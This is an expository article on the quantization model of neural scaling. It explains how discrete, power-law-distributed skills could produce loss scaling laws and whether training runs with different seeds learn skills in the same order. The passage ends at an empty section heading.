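# The quantization model of neural scaling: do networks learn the same features in the same order?

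## Scaling laws, sudden abilities and repeated training runs

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of what a neural network learns when it is made larger or trained for longer on more data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, that a network either has a piece or lacks it, and that training adds the most useful pieces first. They called these pieces quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or a skill such as continuing a numerical sequence. The name comes from Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the more common use of "quantization" in machine learning, which means storing a network's numbers at low precision.

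Michaud and colleagues had language models chiefly in mind, and most of the evidence for and against the theory comes from them.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It receives the text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ..." is likely to continue with "blue", "green" or "clear", and very unlikely to continue with "refrigerator".

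Cross-entropy loss measures how good such predictions are. For a single token it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and the unit is the bit. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, the same as for calling a fair coin flip. A probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, one in a thousand costs about 10, and complete certainty in the right token costs nothing. A model that knew nothing, and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, would lose 15.6 bits on every one. The figure that researchers usually plot is the average over a large sample of text. (Some use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, at about 1.44 bits to the nat. The choice of unit has no effect on the exponents discussed below.)

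Training changes the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. They start at random values. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of text, and the training algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

### What a scaling law says

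Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. (Their parameter counts leave out the tables that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.) They found that loss falls as a power law in each of these quantities, provided that the others are plentiful enough not to hold the network back. A power law is a relation in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. For the number of parameters N, theirs reads

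L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N_c is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent, 0.076, says how steeply loss falls. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. The cut is the same 5% whether the network grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion, and so the relation plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. It is also a slow one. Ten times the parameters takes off about 16%, and halving the loss would need a network about 9,000 times as large.

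A law of this form cannot hold forever, since it would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero and no predictor can know in advance everything that a writer will say. Later studies therefore added a constant to the formula, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the irreducible loss, or the entropy of natural text. In that form the power law governs only the reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor. Suppose the floor were 2 bits and a network's loss were 3. At an exponent of 0.076, a doubling of parameters would take 5% off the one reducible bit and leave a loss of about 2.95. (Adding a floor changes the fitted exponent too, so figures from the two kinds of fit are not interchangeable.)

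Scaling laws of this kind guide large training decisions across the industry, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, because a developer can fit the curve on small networks and extend it to a large one before paying to train it. The origin of these laws is much less settled, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still listed the reason cross-entropy follows a power law as unclear. The quantization model is one proposed explanation.

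### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

What prompted the model was a mismatch between the average loss and particular abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models do no better than guessing and large ones do much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Arithmetic is the standard example. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, recount how the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI released in 2020, handled the addition of three-digit numbers. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models behaved similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%: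 below 6 billion parameters they stayed under 30%, while the full model of 280 billion reached 60%. Nothing in the loss curve marks these points. (Researchers dispute how much of the abruptness comes from scoring that gives no credit for near misses, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews.)

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues point out that one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance changes slowly, much as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the season. If a skill matters for one token in a million, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 10 bits to zero, the average loss falls by only 0.00001 bits. Thousands of such jumps, spread over the range of scales, would look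 like a smooth decline.

Averaging alone does not explain why the smooth decline in loss should follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies with which text requires different quanta follow a power law, in which case the loss can follow one too.

Researchers can look for jumps by comparing finished models of different sizes. A single network may also change suddenly during training, and researchers can follow that change step by step.

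An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram predictor guesses the next token from the previous n−1 by counting what followed them in a body of text. After "once upon a", for example, a 4-gram predictor gives "time" a high probability. These predictors are a convenient baseline because researchers can check how closely a network's probabilities match theirs without examining the network's internals. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made this comparison for more than 1,400 saved copies of networks.

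An induction head instead makes predictions from the text at hand. It is an attention head, a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the head raises the probability of "sat". The rule works equally well on strings of random tokens that never appeared in the training text, where n-gram counts would fail. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as particularly important for in-context learning, the ability to pick up new associations from the input without any change to the weights.

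Induction heads form abruptly early in training, and Olsson and colleagues found that this causes a visible bump in the loss curve. Such a bump is unusual, and it appears because repeated text is common enough for the change to affect the average loss. They remark that learning arithmetic would have only a microscopic effect on the same curve.

### Checkpoints and seeds

To find out when a network learns something, researchers save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. The Pythia models, a public suite often used for this purpose, have 154 checkpoints per run: one from before training, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 to the end at step 143,000. The early checkpoints are close together because much changes in the first few hundred steps.

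Every training run involves chance. A number called the seed determines the random values the weights start from and the order of the training data, so changing only the seed yields a different network. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) warn in *PolyPythias* that conclusions from single runs may mislead. They trained nine more runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size including the originals.

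Networks trained with different seeds can predict text about equally well on average and still differ in what they can do. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with eight seeds, using networks of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly from seed to seed, even when the order of the data stayed the same and only the starting weights differed. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits, was relatively stable.

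### Three separate questions

Discussions of the quantization model tend to run together three questions:

- Does learning come in discrete units at all?
- Does a single run learn those units in order of usefulness?
- Do different runs share the same order?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Training runs could share an order without learning discrete skills, if every network gradually improved at short word patterns and then gradually at long ones. Runs could also share an order that has little to do with usefulness, for instance if networks always learned easy skills before useful but difficult ones. Or each run might learn skills only roughly in order of usefulness, with the random starting weights deciding the order of similarly useful skills, so that two runs would learn them in different orders.

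Michaud and colleagues argue that networks learn discrete units, or quanta, in order of usefulness. They limit the claim about order to "optimally trained networks". If every run were optimal, used the same data and drew on the same set of quanta, all runs would learn the quanta in the same order, because the data would determine how useful each quantum is. Real training is not optimal, though, and how far it departs from the ideal has to be measured.

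"The quantization model of neural scaling" goes some way towards proposing a shared order. It claims that a larger network learns more of the same list than a smaller one does, but its experiments could not test this across seeds. In an artificial task built to fit the theory, networks learned the parts roughly in order of frequency, and the results became noisier when network size varied. The paper suggests that the starting weights may have influenced which parts a network learned. The language-model experiments had one run at each size, and the paper acknowledges that several seeds per size would have helped to tell real jumps from noise. Michaud (2023), in a talk with the same title, added that whether the theory describes language modelling at all is complicated.

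A shared order therefore needs its own evidence. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to test for one directly in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, and call it "a stronger claim than the quanta hypothesis alone". Loss curves cannot show whether networks share an order. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of Pythia runs that differed only in their seed. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the predictions grew less alike even though loss kept falling at every model size, so the networks were improving in different ways.

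The answers matter for forecasting. Developers can predict the loss of a network before they build it, but they cannot infer from the loss which abilities the network will have. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a harmful ability could appear at scale as abruptly as three-digit addition did. If the quantization model is right, developers could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text, and from that work out roughly how large a network must be, or how long it must train, to acquire the skill. Such a forecast depends on networks learning skills in order of usefulness. If the order varies widely between runs, the forecast can at best give the odds that a particular run will acquire the skill by that point.

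They also matter for whether findings about one network carry over to the next. Michaud and colleagues hope that understanding a network might come down to listing its quanta, and such a list would be far more useful if it applied to other networks too. Hebbar and Hubinger consider the same problem for safety in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, and leave open how much of it there is. If there is a lot, two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe could end up with models that behave differently in ways that matter, and they might have to copy each other's procedures very exactly to share a safety result. Path dependence can be low even without a shared order, since two runs can learn features in different orders and still end up with the same ones. In that case a finding about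 one finished network would hold for the other, but a test on a half-trained copy of the first would be a poor guide to the second at the same step.

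## The three premises and the power laws that follow

The quantization model rests on three premises, which Michaud and colleagues call QH1 to QH3, for "quantization hypothesis". QH1 is that quanta are discrete, QH2 is that they have a natural order, and QH3 is that the frequencies of their use follow a power law. Together, the premises determine the loss of a network that has learned a given number of quanta. A scaling law for parameters, data or training time also requires assumptions about the resources needed to learn a quantum, and those assumptions can fail even if all three premises hold.

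### QH1: discrete quanta

Since a network has either learned a quantum or not, one can describe it by a string of bits, with a 1 in position k if it has learned the k-th quantum and a 0 otherwise. A network that has learned the first, second and fourth of five quanta has the string 11010. Under QH1, the architecture and weights affect the average loss only by determining this string.

The formulas below all depend on the number of quanta learned, so they would be meaningless without discreteness. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete in this way. They grant that it might be simpler to treat scaling as smooth from the start.

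The idea had a precedent in work on small networks. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, trained transformers on artificial tasks and looked for phase changes, in which the loss stays high for a while, drops quickly and levels off. In one task the input is a series of numbers, exactly one of which is 10 or more, and the network must repeat that number at the end. This takes ten separate rules, one for each possible number, and each rule showed its own phase change. They conjectured that the loss curve of a large network is the sum of many such changes at different points in training, and that scaling laws may follow from the statistics of the circuits involved, where a circuit is a set of weights that carries out one identifiable computation. They labelled this as speculation and did not say what the statistics might be, which is the subject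 of QH2 and QH3.

### QH2: a natural order

The Q Sequence is the list of quanta from most to least useful. Under QH2, an optimally trained network learns the quanta in this order, so its bit string is always a row of 1s followed by a row of 0s. For 100 quanta, QH2 allows only 101 of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible strings. The loss then depends only on n, the number of quanta learned.

If, contrary to QH2, networks learned a finite list of quanta in random order, each new quantum would bring the same gain on average, and the expected loss would fall in a straight line until the list ran out. The scaling curve is steep at first and then gets steadily flatter only because the network learns the quanta with the largest gains first. QH2 also rules out the possibility that scaling up completely changes what a network learns instead of adding to it. Michaud and colleagues leave that possibility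 open for real language models.

A quantum's usefulness is how much it reduces the average loss, which equals its use frequency times the average saving on the tokens where it helps. A quantum that helps on one token in 1,000 and saves 5 bits there reduces the average loss by 0.005 bits. One that helps on one token in 500 and saves 2 bits reduces it by 0.004 bits, so it comes later in the Q Sequence even though it is used twice as often. Ordering quanta by usefulness and by frequency gives the same sequence if every quantum saves the same amount where it helps, as the basic derivation assumes.

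### QH3: power-law use frequencies

QH3 gives the use frequencies a definite form. The k-th quantum helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) stands for the sum 1 + 2^−(α+1) + 3^−(α+1) + ..., which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 1, the first quantum helps on 61% of tokens, the second on 15%, the third on 7% and the tenth on 0.6%. A smaller α makes the decline slower, so that rare quanta account for more of the text.

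With other frequency distributions, the loss may not follow a power law in n. If a hundred quanta all had the same frequency, the loss would fall linearly with n and reach its floor at the hundredth quantum. If each quantum had half the frequency of the one before, each new quantum would halve the remaining loss, so the decline would be exponential.

Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law, known as Zipf's law. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies of quanta do too, but they could test this only roughly because nobody can simply count quanta as they can words.

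### The loss after n quanta

Two more assumptions simplify the calculation. The first is that every token is monogenic, meaning that its prediction depends on at most one quantum. (The term comes from genetics, where a monogenic trait depends on a single gene. Tokens that depend on several quanta are polygenic.) The second is that learning any quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that depend on it by the same amount, from b to a.

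A network that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of a on the tokens that belong to those quanta, and b on all others:

L_n = a (p_1 + ... + p_n) + b (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

Since all the frequencies add up to 1, the first bracket equals 1 minus the second, which gives

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

In words, the loss above a is the gain per quantum times the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. It remains to add up the tail of the power law. For large n an integral approximates the sum well:

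(n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + ... ≈ ∫ x^−(α+1) dx from n to infinity = n^−α / α

Putting this into the previous line gives the central result,

L_n ≈ L_∞ + C n^−α

where L_∞ = a is the irreducible loss and C = (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)). The frequencies fall with exponent α+1 and the loss only with exponent α, because the loss depends on all the quanta that are still missing and not just on the next one.

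### Parameters, examples and training steps

So far the curve is a function of n, which nobody can observe. Michaud and colleagues connect the curve to measurable resources by working out, for each resource, how many quanta a network can learn when only that resource is limited.

For parameter scaling, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters has room for n = N/c quanta, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α, so α_N = α. This argument treats size only as storage space, though the paper acknowledges that larger networks also learn more efficiently.

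For data, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains τ examples that use it, where τ is the same for every quantum. (If τ varied between quanta, this would affect the order in which they are learned, which the next section discusses.) A training set of D examples contains about D p_k that use quantum k, so the last quantum learned, n, satisfies D p_n = τ. Because p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). So α_D = α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α_N. It is smaller because each further quantum takes up no more of the network's capacity than the last but is rarer, so disproportionately more text is needed to provide τ examples of it.

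This law concerns training sets that the network sees many times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same derivation to networks that train repeatedly on a few hundred million tokens of text, and counts only unique tokens as data. Repeating the corpus adds no new examples of a rare skill, so on this account extra passes cannot bring a quantum over the threshold.

If the network sees each example only once, its performance may be limited by how fast it learns. The number of steps needed to learn quantum k is assumed to be proportional to 1/p_k, because a quantum with half the frequency contributes half as much to the average gradient, the signal used to update the weights. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T n^(α+1). After S steps the network has n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and α_S = α/(α+1), the same exponent as for data. This derivation tacitly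 assumes that the network learns all its quanta in parallel. If it learned them one at a time, the learning times would add up and the loss would fall more slowly.

All three derivations also assume that the quanta are independent, meaning that no quantum is a prerequisite for another and that the time or data needed to learn one does not depend on which others the network has already learned.

### A worked example

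Suppose that α = 1, τ = 100, and every quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from 1 bit to 0. The figures below are for a network with 10 quanta and one with 100. Here c is again the number of parameters per quantum, and T is the number of steps needed to learn the first quantum.

| | 10 quanta | 100 quanta | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining loss | 0.058 bits | 0.006 bits | about a tenth |
| Parameters | 10c | 100c | 10 times |
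| Training examples | about 16,000 | about 1.6 million | 100 times |
| Training steps | 100T | 10,000T | 100 times |

The figures for data come from the threshold. The tenth quantum helps on 0.61% of examples, so it takes about 16,000 examples to include 100 that use it. The hundredth quantum is a hundred times rarer. (The remaining loss in the table is the exact sum of the frequencies. The integral would give 0.061 bits after 10 quanta, and for 100 quanta the difference is negligible.)

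Language has a much longer tail than this. If α were 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for parameters, 10 quanta would leave 80% of the reducible loss and 100 quanta would leave 67%. Most of the reducible loss would come from quanta that each help on fewer than one token in a thousand. Parameter and data requirements would also grow at nearly the same rate, since learning ten times as many quanta would take ten times the parameters and about twelve times the data.

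Compute combines two of the resources, parameters and training steps, because each step takes more work in a larger network. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) defines compute as the number of parameters (N) times the number of steps. The best way to divide a fixed amount of compute is to give the network just enough steps to learn all the quanta its parameters can hold, so that neither steps nor parameters are wasted. The number of steps must then grow as N^(α+1), so compute grows as N^(α+2), and the loss falls with compute at an exponent of α/(α+2). In the example, a tenfold cut in the loss takes 10 times the parameters and 100 times the steps, or 1,000 times the compute.

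### Hutter's model of learning from examples

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the exponent for data from what he considered plausibly the simplest model that could produce one. Each example in his model contains a single feature, which determines the correct answer. The learner is a lookup table that stores every feature it has seen together with the answer, so it makes errors only on features it has not seen before. One example is therefore enough to learn a feature, so τ = 1 in the terms above.

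Feature k has frequency p_k, so it is missing from D examples with probability (1 − p_k)^D. The expected error on the next example is the sum of p_k (1 − p_k)^D over all features. Common features contribute almost nothing because the learner has nearly always seen them, and very rare ones contribute little because they seldom come up. Most of the error comes from features with a frequency of about 1/D. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α+1, the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

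Hutter also worked out the error for other frequency distributions. If m features are equally common, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/D, which is also a power law but a far steeper one than researchers observe in practice. Frequencies that fall even faster give roughly the same result. A power law in data is therefore weak evidence for QH3, since many distributions lead to one. The small measured exponents are better evidence. So is the power law in parameters, because with exponentially falling frequencies and equal capacity per quantum, the loss would fall exponentially as the network grew.

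As a check on real text, he took the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a collection of files for testing data compression. More than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The learning curve for classifying the words followed a power law reasonably well over a middle range, then fell faster because a finite text contains a finite number of words. Any real list of quanta would presumably be finite too, so its power law would also eventually break down.

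A learner that needs only one example depends heavily on luck. In a single run of Hutter's model, the error at any moment is either 0 or 1, so a curve appears only after averaging over many runs or over time. Michaud and colleagues point out that a threshold well above one example makes the curve less noisy. Such a threshold is also more plausible for skills that a network cannot simply memorise. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with data built up in layers by the rules of an artificial grammar. A network can infer such rules only from correlations, and the sample needed to distinguish these from chance grows exponentially with the number of layers.

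Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but maintained that it captures a true reason why loss scales with data. His model leaves out network size. The quantization model adds parameters and training steps, and treats the features as skills inside a network. Researchers dispute whether any such account needs a power law in the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) calls the view that it does mainstream, but sides with newer theories in which the loss follows a power law without requiring one in the data.

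### How far the exponents depend on the assumptions

Several of the assumptions behind the derivation are clearly false for real networks. Some of them turn out to matter little.

Take the equal gains. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues work through two alternatives. In one of them, a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor. The saving in bits is then the same for every quantum, however rare, and the power law above the floor is as exact as before. In the other, a network that lacks a quantum falls back on the overall frequency of the token, for a loss of −log p_k, and a network that has the quantum predicts the token perfectly. Rare quanta now save more than common ones, and the loss becomes

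L_n ≈ n^−α (A + B log n)

with constants A and B that depend on α. As n grows, the logarithm changes so slowly that the curve approaches a power law with the original exponent.

That approach can take a long time, however. With α = 1, the formula gives an apparent exponent of 0.78 between 10 and 100 quanta and 0.89 between 1,000 and 10,000. With α = 0.076 the apparent exponent would be only about 0.04 even at a million quanta. The curve would look like a perfectly good power law, but anyone who read α off its slope would get little more than half the true value. (If the savings grew with rank as a power of k, the exponent would change for good, a case that neither alternative covers.)

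All-or-nothing learning matters even less for the exponents. The 2023 derivation did not start from the equations by which a network learns. Nam and colleagues started from those equations for a simplified model with one built-in function per skill. The strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which imitates two layers of a network. Growth in one number speeds up growth in the other, so a skill's strength follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. All skills follow the same curve at a speed proportional to their frequency, so the model implies learning times proportional to 1/p_k without a separate assumption. At any moment, only skills in a narrow band of frequencies around the current frontier are half formed, and they affect the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent. The exponents for parameters, data and steps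 are exactly the same as in the 2023 derivation.

They also derived how plentiful the other resources must be for each law to hold. The data law holds only if N^(α+1) is much larger than D, where N is the number of skills the model has room for. The parameter law requires the number of training steps to grow faster than N^(α+1). If two resources are scarce at once, the curve may not show any of these exponents. Combining the limits requires a joint scaling law, which a later section covers.

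Actual networks follow the predicted exponents less closely, even on the artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built to fit the theory. The task consists of 500 subtasks, and each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position indicates which subtask to solve. For each subtask, the network must learn which three of the last 100 bits matter and determine whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Each subtask is therefore a quantum by construction, and the subtask frequencies follow a power law with an α that the researchers chose. The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on up to 5 million examples.

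The loss did follow power laws in all three resources, but with somewhat different exponents:

- For training steps with α = 0.4, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.29, and the measured one was 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time than expected: the time to learn one grew as p_k^−0.81 and not as 1/p_k. That alone would raise the prediction to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks may explain some of the rest, since the loss falls faster as a network nears the end of a finite list.
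- For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. Here the experimenters suspected their own procedure, which judged each run at the point of lowest test loss, before the network had learned everything it could from its examples. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the threshold assumption requires.
- For parameters, the exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large, perhaps because size affects how well training works as well as how much a network can store.

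The exponents are off by this much even where QH1 and QH3 are true by design. We therefore cannot tell from an exponent measured on language whether the premises hold for language, because a mismatch might come from the auxiliary assumptions and a match might be coincidence.

### Missing quanta

The loss curve is even less informative about QH2. In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud considered a network that permanently skips every M-th quantum but learns the rest in the order of the Q Sequence. Its loss curve has the same exponent but levels off at a higher value.

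The reason is that the skipped quanta are themselves spread along a power law. Suppose M = 10, so that the network misses quanta 10, 20, 30 and so on. Their frequencies add up to 10^−(α+1), whatever the network does about the others. With the numbers of the worked example this is 0.01 bits, a fixed amount that no increase in scale removes. Among the quanta that the network can learn, nine tenths of the original tail lie beyond any given point n. The loss is therefore

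L_n ≈ L_∞ + 0.01 + 0.9 C n^−α

which has a higher floor and a slightly smaller constant, but the same α. A second network might miss quanta 5, 15, 25 and so on instead. Its curve would have the same slope again, and its floor would be higher by 0.03 bits instead of 0.01, because the quanta it skips are a little more common.

Scaling laws are usually fitted with the floor as one of the unknowns. Such a fit would not reveal either gap, because it would count the missing quanta as part of the irreducible loss. Two networks that lack entirely different skills can therefore have loss curves with the same exponent. Their floors differ, but comparing the floors would require runs large enough for the curves to flatten out, and language models are usually still improving when training ends.

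## What sets the order of learning: frequency, difficulty and prerequisites

Researchers cannot tell from the loss curve whether a real network follows the Q Sequence, so they have to record when each skill appears. This is easiest with artificial tasks, where they know the full list of skills in advance and control how often each one comes up.

### What "the same order" means

Researchers can order skills by the training step at which a network acquires them, by the smallest dataset from which a network learns them, or by the smallest network that learns them. Only the first order can be observed within a single training run. The other two come from comparing separately trained networks, so a skill might be present in a network of 100 neurons, missing at 150 and present again at 200. The quantization model predicts the same order in all three cases because it assumes that a shortage of any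 resource limits how many quanta a network learns, but not their order.

Two runs can also partly agree on the order of learning. Suppose one run learns four skills in the order A, B, C, D and another learns them in the order B, A, C, D. The runs share a partial order, in which only some pairs have a fixed order. A and B both come before C, and C comes before D, but either A or B may come first. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones.

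A rank correlation between the orders in which two networks learn skills depends heavily on which skills are tested. If the skills range from very easy to very hard, the correlation will be high even if the networks disagree about the order of every pair of similarly difficult skills. The same two networks could have a correlation near zero on a list of ten skills of similar difficulty.

Order is also different from timing. If a second run takes twice as many steps to learn every skill, it still learns them in the same order. Two runs whose timing agrees to within 10% can learn skills in a different order if those skills are less than 10% apart. Skills that appear between the same two checkpoints count as tied, so widely spaced checkpoints hide differences in order.

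The order of learning matters to the finished network only to the extent that training is path dependent. An early feature can block a later one, because once a network predicts a token well by one method, that token contributes little to the gradient. The network may then never learn a second method that another run happened to find first, and the two networks could behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. But later circuits may also replace earlier ones, in which case the order would not affect the finished network.

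### An experiment in which only frequency varies

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, to fit their theory, and it also tests the order of learning. In a miniature version, each input has three control bits, which select one of three subtasks, and five task bits. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of 1s among certain task bits is odd or even. Suppose subtask 2 uses task bits 1, 3 and 4, and subtask 3 uses task bits 1, 2 and 3. In the input 010 10110, the second control bit is on, so the relevant task bits are 1, 1 and 1, and the answer is odd. If the control bits change to 001 and the task bits stay the same, the relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1, and the answer is even.

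The network receives only inputs and answers, and has to find out which bits matter for each subtask. Finding two of the three relevant bits doesn't help it predict the answer, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and determines whether the total is odd or even.

In the full version, with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, the commonest subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Michaud and colleagues trained their networks for 200,000 steps, using Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly, at a different time for each one, and the average over all 500 fell smoothly. (A later section covers whether the network makes hidden progress during the flat stretch.)

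The networks learned roughly in order of frequency, but this does not establish that separate runs share an order. All the networks in the data experiment had the same size and seed, so they started from identical weights. In the noisier size experiment, the networks differed in both starting weights and size.

The design also removes most other influences on the order. Every subtask involves three bits, so all are about equally hard, and solving any of them lowers the loss on its examples by the same amount. None is a prerequisite for another. The experiment shows that networks learn skills roughly in order of frequency when the skills differ in little else, but it doesn't test whether frequency would still set the order if they also differed in difficulty.

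### Repeated runs, and what a solvable model proves

Nam and colleagues repeated their runs on a smaller version of the task, with five subtasks and α = 0.6. On average over at least ten runs, the subtasks emerged in order of frequency as either training steps or data increased. A network needed about 800 examples of a subtask to learn it, which directly measures the threshold τ for this task. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, five times with α = 0.9. The time at which it began to learn each subtask was inversely proportional to the subtask's frequency, as the theory assumes.

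The order was less reliable when Nam and colleagues varied the size of the network. One subtask takes up about four hidden neurons. In a small share of runs, the network used its few neurons for a rarer subtask and failed a more common one. They suspect this happened because some starting weights may favour a rare subtask by chance.

Five subtasks are a lenient test, however, because their frequencies are far apart. Even the two rarest differ by 43%, whereas neighbours around the hundredth place in a power-law distribution differ by 1% or 2%. A network that always learns the first five in order of frequency could still learn the hundredth and the hundred-and-first in either order.

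The solvable model in the same paper makes it possible to estimate what the starting weights can do. If skill k begins at a small fraction r of its full strength, it reaches half strength after a time proportional to

ln(1/r − 1) / p_k

If every skill starts from the same r, it follows from the model that a network always learns more frequent skills earlier in training. The order across network sizes is an assumption, because the model is defined so that a network of size N has the N most frequent skills.

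Since r appears inside a logarithm, a head start has to be very large to overcome a clear difference in frequency. Suppose a common skill starts at one millionth of its full strength. A skill half as frequent is learned as early only if it starts at one thousandth, a thousand times higher. If the second skill is only 1% less frequent, a starting strength 15% higher is enough. Starting weights should therefore decide the order only when skills are almost equally frequent, at least while the network has room for every skill.

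The same formula shows that skills can be learned in a strict order and still overlap in time. With α = 0.4 and the same starting strength of one millionth, the first skill reaches 95% before the second reaches 5%, and the second reaches 95% before the third reaches 5%. From the third skill on, each skill is still below 95% when the next reaches 5%, and the overlap increases with each later skill.

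### How much order chance encounters allow

The random order of the training examples is a second source of chance. None of these papers shows how often it would reverse the order in which a network learns two quanta, but the calculation is short.

Suppose, as in the derivation of the data law, that a network learns a quantum after encountering it τ times. If encounters are random, the average wait is τ/p_k, with a standard deviation of √τ/p_k. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√τ of the average, or 100% at τ = 1 and 10% at τ = 100.

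If one quantum is twice as frequent as another, each example that involves either of them has a 1/3 chance of involving the rarer one. The rarer quantum is learned first if it accounts for at least τ of the first 2τ − 1 such examples. This happens a third of the time at τ = 1, 6% of the time at τ = 10, and less than once in a million at τ = 100.

The table gives the chance that the rarer quantum of a pair is learned first. The last three rows use α = 0.4, and the last column uses the threshold that Nam and colleagues measured.

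| Pair of quanta | τ = 1 | τ = 100 | τ = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twice as frequent as the other | 33% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 10th and 11th | 47% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 100th and 101st | 50% | 46% | 39% |
| 100th and 120th | 44% | 4% | under 0.0001% |

Quanta far down the sequence have nearly the same frequency as their neighbours, so the order in which neighbours are learned is nearly random. The range over which quanta are often learned out of order grows in proportion to their rank. With τ = 100 and α = 0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured for parameters, the 1,100th quantum would be learned before the 1,000th almost a quarter of the time, but the 2,000th almost never would.

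The quantization model therefore predicts that networks learn quanta in roughly the same order, with random swaps between close neighbours. These swaps barely lower the rank correlation between runs. For 500 quanta with α = 0.4 and τ = 100, it would be about 0.98, even though two runs would disagree about half the time on whether the 100th or 101st quantum comes first. So both a high rank correlation and frequent disagreement about close neighbours are compatible with the model. If runs disagreed on the order of skills whose frequencies differ severalfold, that would be evidence against it.

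These figures assume that the two runs train on their examples in independent random orders. If they train on the same data in the same order, this source of swaps disappears and only the starting weights differ. Real text could also produce more swaps than the table suggests, because rare skills come in bursts. A single document of chess games might require the same skill hundreds of times, and then the skill might not come up again for millions of tokens. A hundred encounters that arrive in five bursts would give a spread closer to that for τ = 5 than for τ = 100.

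### Skills that compete for the same weights

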